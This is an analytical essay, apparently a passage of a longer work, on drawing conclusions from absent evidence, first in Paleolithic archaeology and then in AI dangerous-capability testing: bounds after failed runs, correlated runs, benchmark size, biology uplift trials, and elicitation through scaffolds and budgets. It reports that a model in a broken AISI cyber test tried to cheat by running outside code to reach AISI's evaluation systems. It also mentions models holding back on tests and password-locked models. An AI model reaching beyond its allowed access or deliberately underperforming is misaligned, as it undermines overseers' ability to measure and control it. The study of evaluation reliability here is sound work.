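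The Lower Paleolithic may be more like the Mbuti case. The oldest perforated shell beads that Stibbard-Hawkes lists date to about 142,000 years ago, long after the period ended. If earlier hominins had rituals without beads, those rituals may have involved mostly song, movement, body paint and wood.

The study also suggests that archaeologists should be careful about inferring the order in which things were invented from the order in which they appear in the record. When traded parts were excluded, only cooking tools and tools for making other things had more than a 10% chance of containing a durable component in all three groups. For clothing, the chance was 1% or 2%. If a group had invented clothes and hammers on the same day, the oldest hammers archaeologists found would probably be much older than the oldest clothes.

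### Three assumptions about ancient minds

Stibbard-Hawkes uses these results to criticise how researchers reason about extinct humans. Some assume that people with modern minds would inevitably leave durable symbols. The archaeologist Steven Mithen, for instance, thought it "intuitively unlikely" that people would have expressed themselves in perishable materials without also using bone and stone. The Mbuti are close to a counterexample. The archaeologist Robert Kelly and his colleagues are more cautious. They accept that many prehistoric societies capable of symbolism left few obvious symbols, but provisionally assume that a population with invisible forms of symbolism will also have visible ones.

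The first trace of a mental ability shows only that the ability existed by then, but researchers also use it to date when the ability began. Richard Klein argues that undeniable art and ornaments appeared only 50,000 to 40,000 years ago, and that full language probably did too. Frederick Coolidge and his colleagues interpret the ivory carvings of that era as a sign that a genetic or epigenetic change had improved human working memory. But nobody thinks people a thousand years ago lacked laptops because their brains were different. Beads require string, which somebody had to invent, and a new technique can spread quickly once enough people live close together. Stibbard-Hawkes thinks invention and learning explain the sudden appearance of figurines more simply than a change in the brain does.

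Stibbard-Hawkes's most far-reaching criticism is of the "primitive null", the practice of treating ancient species as mentally primitive until somebody proves otherwise. Archaeologists recently found wooden structures about 476,000 years old at Kalambo Falls in Zambia, and the lead researcher told an interviewer that he would never have expected anyone before *Homo sapiens* to be able to plan them. Stibbard-Hawkes notes that such surprises keep happening, and that when researchers revise their consensus, they almost always credit more ancient people with sophisticated minds. He suggests that researchers start from an agnostic position, or even assume that every member of the genus *Homo* had abilities comparable to ours until the evidence shows otherwise.

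The repeated surprises are weaker support for this than they seem. A new discovery can only move the oldest known example of something further back in time, so researchers would keep revising their dates in that direction even if their starting assumption had been sensible. Reanalysis sometimes makes a date more recent again. The surprises do show that researchers were too confident about what earlier people could not do.

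Stibbard-Hawkes also says that inferring a lack of ability from a lack of artefacts appears to be a logical fallacy. If sophisticated artefacts show a sophisticated mind, it doesn't follow that a people without them lacked one. He is right that missing artefacts don't prove a lack of ability, but they can still lower the odds that a people had it, and his own figures help us judge by how much.

### In defence of arguing from absence

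In one of the commentaries published with the study, Matteo Bedetti and Colin Allen agree that poor preservation can hide an ability, but point out that sometimes there is no evidence of a behaviour because the species wasn't capable of it. They see a clear pattern over the past few million years in which brains grew larger while hominins made more varied tools and moved into new habitats. They question why we should assume that the first members of *Homo* had minds like ours. They would rather drop default assumptions and judge each species on the evidence available for it.

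The growth in brain size is a strong objection to the idea that all of *Homo* should be presumed modern until proven otherwise. Skulls last much better than barkcloth, so the loss of perishable materials can't have created a false appearance of growth. But brain size doesn't settle the question of ritual, because *Homo heidelbergensis*, late in the Lower Paleolithic, had a brain not much smaller than ours, and nobody knows how large a brain ritual requires.

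The length of the Lower Paleolithic is another reason to take the absence seriously. Stibbard-Hawkes's lists cover at most 80 years, whereas Lower Paleolithic hominins made stone tools for roughly three million years, eventually across much of Africa, Europe and Asia. A single group might leave nothing durable for generations, but if ritual was widespread for millions of years, some groups should have repeatedly developed durable forms of it.

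Stibbard-Hawkes acknowledges that modern humans might differ from earlier ones in how readily they reinvent durable symbols, even if many groups never make any. If so, a broad change over time across many sites could still reveal a change in mental ability. He calls the idea logical but unproven, and admits that his data can't settle it.

His main counterexample is Australia and the islands to its northwest, where modern humans have lived for at least 50,000 years but left much less early symbolic evidence than people in Europe did. One likely reason is that Aboriginal Australians made many of their ornaments from perishable materials. But archaeologists have found ochre, shells carried over long distances and possibly ancient art there. Australia is therefore better evidence that modern people can leave little trace over a very long time than that they can leave none.

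Lluís Barceló-Coblijn's commentary also unintentionally gives some support to the argument from absence. He notes that the Mbuti paint repeating diamond patterns on barkcloth, and that people engraved a similar pattern at Blombos Cave in South Africa about 75,000 years ago. He argues that all modern humans share the mental ability behind such patterns. The barkcloth would rot, as Stibbard-Hawkes says, but the Blombos engravings are on ochre and have lasted, so at least one group did put this kind of pattern on a durable material.

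Yotam Ben-Oren and colleagues argue, by contrast, that people could have had every ability that symbolism requires and still not made any symbolic objects, perishable or durable. For an artefact to appear in the record, somebody has to invent it, others have to adopt it, and it has to survive. Symbols may also have been of little use until groups became larger and more connected. As evidence, they cite behaviours that appear once and then vanish for a very long time. After the structures at Kalambo Falls, the next architecture they mention was built by Neanderthals in a French cave about 176,000 years ago, followed by another long gap until after 50,000 years ago.

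If they are right, the absence of traces could be good evidence that early hominins did not hold rituals but poor evidence that these hominins were incapable of them. They draw an analogy with chimpanzees, which have no language in the wild but can learn some signs from people.

Matthias Blessing complains that archaeologists accept ornaments as symbolic when *Homo sapiens* made them but not when Neanderthals did. He argues that one genuine symbolic object would be enough to show that a species was capable of symbolism. He is equally critical of colleagues who call an object symbolic merely because they can't think of a practical use for it. If one object is enough, archaeologists need to apply the same strict standard to every species.

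### Which rituals can archaeologists rule out?

Burial is the best candidate for a ritual that archaeology could rule out. In caves where people lived, archaeologists find human skeletons from about 100,000 years ago onward with their bones still in position, sometimes in dug pits. They don't find such skeletons in older layers of similar caves. Bones can last a very long time in a cave, and burial protects a body from scavengers. If Lower Paleolithic hominins had regularly buried their dead where they lived, excavators should have found some of the graves by now. Old cave deposits are rarer than recent ones, so a few early burials might have escaped notice, but a widespread custom probably would not have.

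That argument does not extend to other ways of treating the dead. A group that let a river carry away its dead would leave no graves. Songs, dances and body paint made from plants would also leave no trace. For rituals of this kind, p in Wallach's formula is close to zero. Digging another hundred caves could strengthen the case against early burial, but we would still learn almost nothing about whether *Homo erectus* sang for the dead.

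## How much can a run of failed tests rule out?

AI testers can give a model the same kind of challenge hundreds of times and, if it always fails, calculate how high its true success rate could still be. Archaeologists have no equivalent, because they cannot rerun the Lower Paleolithic to see what else might have survived.

Suppose a model succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts at hacking tasks. If the attempts are independent, meaning that one outcome doesn't affect the chances of another, the probability that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. A model with a 5% success rate would fail 20 times in a row about 36% of the time, so 20 failures are quite compatible with that rate. A model with a 30% success rate would do so less than once in a thousand times. Statisticians usually draw the line at a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the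 success rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 20 failures the bound is about 14%, and after 300 it is about 1%.

When p is small, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. Doctors know this shortcut as the rule of three, from a 1983 paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand called "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?" Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without accidentally cutting a bile duct can exclude a risk above about 3%, but not a smaller one. Eypasch and colleagues give the shortcut for more than 30 cases, because its estimate is too high for small numbers.

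| Failures in a row | Exact 95% upper bound | Shortcut (3/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

The error bars that most people learn to calculate are useless here. Their width depends on the observed success rate, and with no successes it comes out as zero, as if 20 failures had proved that success was impossible. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns more generally against such error bars in evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, the mathematical result behind them.)

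Tests of the most worrying abilities often include very few attempts. When AISI ran its simulated company network, "The Last Ones", Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had ten attempts each and never took over the whole network. Ten failures don't rule out success rates up to 26%. They make it unlikely that either model was as reliable as Mythos Preview, which succeeded three times in ten. A model with a 30% success rate would fail ten times in a row only about 3% of the time, but a model with a 10% success rate would fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time.

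The bound also doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below it, because that probability depends on what someone believed before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* criticises analysts who use an upper bound in later calculations to be cautious, and argues that "it is better to be candid than conservative". After 20 failures, someone who treated the 14% bound as the model's success rate would expect 14 successes in the next 100 attempts, while someone who had considered every success rate equally plausible before the test should expect between four and five.

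### When 300 runs are worth 38

The formula assumes that the runs are independent. In practice, testers often run a small number of tasks many times each. If a model hasn't learned the technique a task requires, it will probably fail on the fifteenth run as well as the first.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar the results of repeated runs are. Each of 16 models attempted 99 programming problems five times under each of two prompts. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five. The within-task correlation is 0 if runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 if runs of the same task always agree. Its median across the models was 0.74, and it ranged from 0.59 to 0.95.

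To correct for this, statisticians calculate an effective sample size by dividing the number of runs by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation. Suppose a model fails 20 tasks 15 times each, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 14 × 0.5, or 8, so the 300 runs are equivalent to about 38 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 1% to about 8%.

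Running the same tasks even more often would hardly help. All the runs of one task together count as at most 1/ρ independent runs, which is two in this example. So twenty tasks count as at most 40 independent runs, even if the testers run each task a thousand times. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found the same pattern when AI models graded answers. Ten gradings of one answer counted as between 1.07 and 1.81 independent gradings.

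Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns that putting an effective sample size into this kind of formula gives only an approximation. A better calculation needs an assumption about how the model's success rate varies from task to task. If the model has no chance on some tasks and about an even chance on each of the others, the bound in the example is about 7.5%. If the success rates are spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, as in the beta-binomial model that Kaur recommends, it is about 4.5%. Both are several times higher than 1%.

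Testers also can't estimate the correlation from a run of pure failures, because the results don't vary. They have to take it from other models or earlier tests. Even that may not be enough if the tasks come from only a few sources, such as two or three hacking competitions. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) often draw on only 2 to 10 sources. With so few, the usual corrections for clustering tend to make results look more precise than they are.

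The 1% bound still holds for how often the model solves these particular 20 tasks, but the concern is how it would do on other tasks of the same kind. Testing it on new tasks tells us more about that than repeating the old ones. Zhou and colleagues found that ordinary error bars, which treat every run as independent, were about half as wide as they should have been for new problems and about twice as wide as necessary for the fixed set. Their problems were short and their settings kept the models' answers fairly consistent, so correlations on long hacking tasks may be different.

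New tasks can be scarce, though. AISI's narrow cyber suite, which it uses to estimate the length of tasks a model can complete, has only six tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more. A model that failed all six on every run might still be able to solve up to 39% of similar tasks.

Testers can also get a smaller upper bound by changing what they count. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) describes a check for false alarms in an automated evaluation procedure. It found none in 20 components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate, below the 20% limit set in advance. Counting each component separately under each set of conditions changes the result to none in 54 and lowers the bound to 5.4%. The paper bases its conclusion on the 20 components and reports the 5.4% figure only as description.

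Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic tested 328 harmful prompts and found that the model gave a worse response than a standard refusal on four of them. That supports a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that cause trouble. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those responses were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of harmful responses from the published figures, though that is the rate that matters most to users.

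### An attacker can try again

Even with a 1% success rate per attempt, a person who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With 300 attempts, the chance is about 95%.

That second figure restates the upper bound. After n failures, testers can't exclude a success rate that would give an attacker a 95% chance of at least one success in the next n attempts. So after 20 failed attempts, testers have ruled out very little about an attacker who also makes 20. To be confident that an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts is below 5%, they would need about 5,800 independent attempts without a success.

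Correlation limits attackers too, since repeating an attack doesn't help if the model lacks the technique for that target. But an attacker who doesn't care which company to rob can try others, and needs only one that the model can break into. Retries are also more useful when success is easy to recognise. A hacker knows at once that a break-in has worked, but someone with 100 recipes for a toxin may have no easy way to tell which one is right.

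### How far can a clean result move the odds?

An upper bound shows which success rates remain possible. Kaur instead calculates how much a clean result should change someone's beliefs. The paper is mainly about red-teaming, in which testers send a model prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. How often the model responds harmfully may depend on its tendency to comply as well as its ability, but the same mathematics applies to failed attempts at a task.

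Kaur compares an elevated rate of harmful responses, p, with an acceptable rate that is half as high. After n independent prompts with no harmful response, the likelihood ratio in favour of the acceptable rate is

((1 − p/2) / (1 − p))^n

AdvBench is a widely cited set of 520 harmful prompts. If the elevated rate is 1%, a clean result on all 520 favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1, which is strong evidence. If the elevated rate is 0.1%, the ratio is only about 1.3, because a clean result is likely at either rate. That is roughly the same as Wallach's ratio for a single walk across a field.

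Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result could move the odds within a given budget. A benchmark reaches this ceiling for evidence of safety when testers use every prompt the budget allows and see no harmful response. Rescoring or reformatting the same results cannot raise the ceiling. The table gives Kaur's calculations of how many independent prompts, all without a harmful response, are needed to meet different standards of evidence.

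| Standard | Elevated rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the odds towards safety by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Have at most a 5% chance of a clean result at the elevated rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Shift the odds by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Shift the odds by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

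Which row matters depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds that the model is unsafe, and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, needs the last row.

If 100,000 prompts is the most anyone can run, the odds cannot even double when the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that below this limit no feasible benchmark of this kind can provide useful evidence of safety, and that developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks. Nobody has good measurements of the rates, so Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, falls below the limit. A scorer that also counts borderline responses will record a higher rate, which may put a danger above the limit.

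### Can a clean result outweigh a failure?

Kaur also compares a clean result on 520 prompts with a result with exactly one harmful response. When the elevated rate is above about 0.13%, the clean result is the stronger evidence. This is consistent with the point that one genuine success proves that a model can do something, because under both of Kaur's hypotheses the model sometimes responds harmfully, and the hypotheses differ only about how often.

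Testers should expect about five harmful responses in 520 prompts at an elevated rate of 1%, and between two and three at the acceptable rate. Finding only one favours the lower rate by about 7 to 1, and finding none favours it by about 14 to 1. A single harmful response counts against the model only if the elevated rate is below about 0.27%. Kaur states this in the body of the paper, but the abstract's claim that a clean test run can outweigh "a single reproduced failure" is easy to misread. The claim does not justify dismissing a demonstrated ability to make a weapon.

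With very rare harms, by contrast, one harmful response is stronger evidence than a clean result. If the elevated rate is 0.001%, a clean result on AdvBench favours the lower rate by only about 1.003 to 1, while one harmful response favours the elevated rate by almost 2 to 1.

### An audit of eight benchmarks

Kaur applied these calculations to eight published sets of tests, the largest with 2,100 items. Seven of the eight are large enough to have less than a 5% chance of a misleading clean result for harms with a rate of 1%, but none is large enough for harms with a rate of 0.1%. At the lower rate, AdvBench would give a clean result 59% of the time, and StrongREJECT, with 313 prompts, 73% of the time.

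These benchmarks are worse at comparing two models. Suppose a developer halves a model's rate of harmful responses from 1% to 0.5%. In Kaur's simulations, the chance of detecting that improvement (the statistical power) was between 15% and 59% for the eight sets. Researchers commonly aim for 80%, which would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

The audit mostly compares benchmark sizes, since Kaur assumed the harm rates and took only the number of items from each benchmark for these calculations. The items also measure different things. The 250 prompts counted for XSTest are safe ones, which test whether a model refuses too often, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz. The audit shows that the sets are too small to exclude rare harms, but it can't show which is the best test.

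### "Incapable under any elicitation"

All these bounds apply to a success rate under particular conditions. A developer who says that a model *cannot* do something usually means that it would fail whatever prompts, tools or further training anyone used. Kaur concludes that a clean result has a likelihood ratio of about 1 on that broader claim, however many prompts the testers tried. A model with an ability that appears only with a tool the testers didn't provide would fail their tests as reliably as a model without the ability. A reproduced success, by contrast, is strong evidence that the ability exists. If the procedure produces a false success only 1% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 100.

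Kaur's conclusion about clean results holds for an ability that could be hidden in any way, but it is too strong if "however many" covers every narrower claim too. If we knew that any model with the ability would succeed on at least 10% of attempts in a particular set-up, 100 independent failures in that set-up would favour inability by more than 30,000 to 1. But that 10% is hard to know, and archaeologists have the same difficulty with p and α.

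Kaur's discussion of skilled red-teaming supports this narrower reading. If an expert campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a failed campaign is nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one (0.9/0.1). A passive benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm with an elevated rate of 0.1%. But if the same campaign would succeed against 85% of acceptable models, a failure is only 1.5 times as likely with an acceptable model. Interpreting a failure therefore requires knowing how often the method succeeds against acceptable models as well as unsafe ones.

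If an expert sends a model 100 messages and adapts each one to the last reply, the messages are not independent, so the whole campaign counts as one trial. A second trial requires starting again from the beginning, preferably with a different expert.

### Testing a claim of absence

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026) turn the claim of absence into a formal hypothesis test. The testers first choose a threshold, such as a 1% success rate. They then assume that the model's rate is at or above the threshold, and conclude that it is lower only if their results would be very unlikely under that assumption. "Absent" therefore means "rarer than the threshold", so testers can call a capability absent even if the model occasionally succeeds.

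For a threshold of 1%, justifying the conclusion takes at least 299 independent runs without a success. A test of 100 runs is too small, even if every run fails. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting that a model lacked a capability were underpowered for the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims implied.

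A test can also be so strict that a safe model usually fails it. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) analyses the rule of accepting "below 1%" after 299 failures in a row. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% would pass only about 22% of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.1% would pass about 74% of the time. Testers can reduce this problem by making more attempts and allowing one success. If they allow one success in 473 attempts, the risk of wrongly accepting a model at the 1% threshold is still 5%, but a model with a true rate of 0.1% passes about 92% of the time.

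Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose a sequential test, in which the testers recalculate the likelihood ratio after every run and stop once it is high or low enough. Suppose they want to distinguish a 0.1% success rate from a 1% rate, with a 5% risk of error either way. Each failure multiplies the ratio in favour of the lower rate by about 1.009, and each success divides it by 10. They can stop when the ratio reaches 19, which takes 326 failures in a row. A single success would set them back by about 254 runs. If the true rate is 0.1%, they will need roughly 390 runs on average, compared with 628 for a fixed-length test. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi put the saving at up to 40% when the capability is truly absent.

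The risk of wrongly clearing a model also grows with the number of capabilities tested. If a model is exactly at the threshold for 20 capabilities, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it, the chance that at least one test does so is about 64%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 capabilities, 300 clean runs on each would then support a bound of about 2% instead of 1%.

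### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

Some dangers depend on what people can do with a model's help, so testers also run experiments with human participants. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of this kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience to work for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks modeled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and large language models (LLMs), and 76 to use the internet without LLMs.

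The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Of the 77 people with LLMs, 4 completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

In the trial, people with LLMs were 0.79 times as likely to succeed as people without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of novices succeed without LLMs, that interval is compatible with a success rate with LLMs anywhere from less than 2% to about 17%.

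The trial's planners assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group would complete the core tasks, but far fewer participants did. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few completions, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A non-significant result was therefore only about 1.5 times as likely if LLMs had no effect as if they doubled the odds.

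Other results from the trial suggest that LLMs helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the LLM group succeeded about six days earlier. The share of participants who reached a given step was higher in the LLM group for 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that LLMs would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, but it summarizes the results better than "no effect" does.

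Equivalence testing can support a claim that an effect is small. In an ordinary significance test, researchers assume there is no difference and check whether the data contradict that, so a study with too few participants will usually find no significant difference whatever the truth is. In an equivalence test, they assume the difference is large enough to matter, and the data have to contradict that instead. In the usual method, called "two one-sided tests", researchers choose the smallest increase and the smallest decrease they would care about, and conclude that the effect is negligible only if they can reject effects at least that large in both directions. Roughly, the whole confidence interval has to fit between the two limits.

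*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends this approach for studies of whether AI increases people's ability to cause harm. It also advises planning for at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. Its example of such an effect is a fivefold increase in performance.

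The top of the interval in Hong and colleagues' trial is 2.62, so the trial would pass with a fivefold limit and fail with a twofold one. Their statement that LLMs "did not substantially increase" completion is reasonable for someone worried about a fivefold increase but too strong for someone worried about a doubling. Researchers have to set the limit before they see the data, because otherwise they could choose one that the result satisfies.

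Vaccaro and colleagues also advise against relying on strict corrections for multiple tests, which seems to conflict with Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's use of the Bonferroni correction. The advice differs because researchers in an ordinary trial start by assuming that AI has no effect, so a strict correction makes a danger harder to notice. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi start by assuming that the capability is present, and a strict correction then makes it harder to declare a model safe.

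Better statistical analysis would not have made up for the trial having only nine successes. If 6.6% of novices succeed without LLMs, researchers would need roughly 440 people in each group to have a 95% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate with a one-sided test.

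## How do tests miss an ability that a model has?

A test gives a false negative when it fails to find an ability that the model has. Some false negatives happen by chance, which statistical bounds allow for. Others happen because the testers fail to draw out the ability or because the model holds back. More runs make an estimate more precise, but they don't help if something about the test hides the ability every time.

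Either problem can spoil every run at once, much as one process might have destroyed the traces of fire in all 30 caves. Suppose a model with the ability has a 10% chance of failing every run for one of these reasons. Failure on every run is then at most 10 times as likely for a model without the ability as for a model with it. More generally, if that chance is s, this likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/s, however many times the testers run the model.

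Sometimes the test is broken. AISI once misconfigured a cyber test, making it impossible to solve, so the model's failure was worthless as evidence about its hacking ability. There was still some evidence in how the model tried to cheat. It wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert.

### One model, many scores

A language model only produces text. To test whether it can hack, testers need a scaffold, which is software that carries out the commands the model writes, shows it the results and lets it continue. They also choose the prompt, the number of tokens the model may use and the number of answers it may submit. All of these can change the score while the model stays the same. Testers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on examples of the task. This changes the model, but a few examples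 are unlikely to teach it a difficult skill from nothing.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well to a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. For translating French words, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that contains a French dictionary is not, because it supplies the ability. This definition makes it hard to show that a model lacks a capability, since a better prompt may exist that nobody has found. Even irrelevant details in a prompt can matter. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

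Project Naptime, which Google's security researchers described in June 2024, is an early example of how much a scaffold can matter. Models had done badly on Meta's CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, which required them to find and trigger flaws in short programs. The Google team gave models room to reason, a code browser, a debugger, a way to run Python, and repeated attempts with an automatic check. The top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on the "buffer overflow" tests and from 0.24 to 0.76 on the "advanced memory corruption" tests. From the original scores alone, a reader would have concluded that language models were nearly useless for this work.

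The difference can be large outside security too. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on a benchmark of real software problems with low elicitation effort and 62.2% with high effort.

### How much difference does the scaffold make?

Before-and-after comparisons like these often change several things at once. Starace tried to vary only the scaffold, using questions from GAIA, a set of 466 that require AI assistants to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. Starace used the 53 public questions at the easiest level and the 86 at the middle level, and gave five models three attempts at each question with each of three scaffolds. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished.

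The simplest scaffold, ReAct, has one model alternate between thinking and acting. The second divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that checks progress. The third makes the model write a complete plan before it can use any tools.

On the middle level, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst, excluding runs spoiled by a software bug. Counting those runs as failures shrinks the gap to 14 points, because the bug mostly affected the two more elaborate scaffolds, which suited the model better. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, excluding the spoiled runs widened the gap from 10 points to 22. A tester who hadn't noticed the bug would have attributed the failures it caused to the model.

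Some models were less sensitive to the choice of scaffold. GPT-5.5's best and worst scores differed by 4 points on the easiest level and 6 on the middle one, and even these gaps may be partly noise, because the best of three scores will usually be higher than the worst even if all three scaffolds are equally good. Some of the gap between scaffolds may also come from their tools, since ReAct had a web browser where the others had a search tool. That hardly matters to a tester who wants to know what a model can do, because choosing the wrong tools also hides an ability.

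Before collecting any data, Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold, but the results went against this. Among the Anthropic models, the most capable one gained the most from the structured scaffolds on the harder questions. On those questions, the scaffold with a planner, actor and rater beat ReAct for Anthropic's models but not for Google's or OpenAI's, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best when it planned first. Testers therefore can't assume that a scaffold that works well for one company's model will work well for another's.

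Another study that Starace cites, by Ndzomga, compared 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. The ranking of the models stayed stable as the scaffold changed, although their absolute scores were hard to predict. A stable ranking helps a customer choose between two models, but it doesn't help show that a model can't do something, because that claim depends on the absolute score.

Good elicitation takes time. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of its models and did less tuning for the rest. It treats its published figures as reasonable lower bounds.

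Tests with human participants can also miss an ability that a model has. In November 2026 Anthropic published results from an exercise in which teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 for demanding biology projects. No team's report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the teams had significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributes to "specific product surfaces and tool use" and not necessarily to the model. The low scores therefore reflect the software as well as the model, and a group with better software might have done better with the same model.

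### Would a bigger budget change the result?

A model that runs out of tokens before finishing a task might have finished it with more. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested how much the token limit matters. Inference compute is the computing power a model uses while it works on a task. The researchers gave three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) far more tokens than usual, and ran each model on five benchmarks. When a run became too long for the model's context window, a summary replaced its earlier steps. The model could also submit up to 999 answers.

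Each model attempted every task ten times. In five attempts it learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other five it saw only the message "Your answer has been saved". The table shows how much higher the average score was with the larger token budget than with the usual one.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
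| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |

The small gains have different explanations. The software benchmarks already had generous budgets, and the study less than doubled them. HealthBench's budget grew more than 600-fold but the score barely moved, so a shortage of tokens probably wasn't limiting the models. The FrontierMath gain of 11.7 points is less reliable than it looks, because the study used only 12 of the benchmark's problems, and the gain amounts to about one and a half problems per model.

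McFadyen and colleagues also analysed runs that AISI had already collected on two kinds of hacking test. One was a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens per run, and the other was the simulated company network "The Last Ones", with 100 million. To judge whether more tokens would still have helped, they measured how fast the score was rising at the end of the budget:

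growth = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀(2)

They measured the remaining growth in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and called it weak if it was below 1. By this standard, all ten models that attempted the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, as were three of the five models on "The Last Ones" at 100 million. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, and Mythos Preview, the newest, levelled off at a high score.

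The three models that were still improving included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Neither had taken over the whole network in ten attempts, which is consistent with a success rate as high as 26%. That bound applies only to attempts with 100 million tokens, so it doesn't cover an attacker who pays for a billion.

A growth rate of 1 is a low threshold, though. With five runs at each of 71 tasks, two extra successes in the second half of the budget would pass it. On "The Last Ones", one more step in one of five runs would be enough. "Still improving" therefore means that the testers had not found the model's limit, not that the model was close to succeeding.

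Newer models made better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early, while the later models generally kept improving. A budget that was large enough for last year's model may therefore stop this year's model while it is still improving, and a tester who never changes the budget will underrate each new generation by more than the last.

Extra answers raised scores on all five benchmarks where the study measured their effect. The gain from the first answer to the best one ranged from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when it wasn't.

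In these figures, a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most of the benchmarks. Counting the best attempt makes sense for hacking, where success is easy to recognise, but taking the best of 999 answers for a toxin recipe would overstate the danger.

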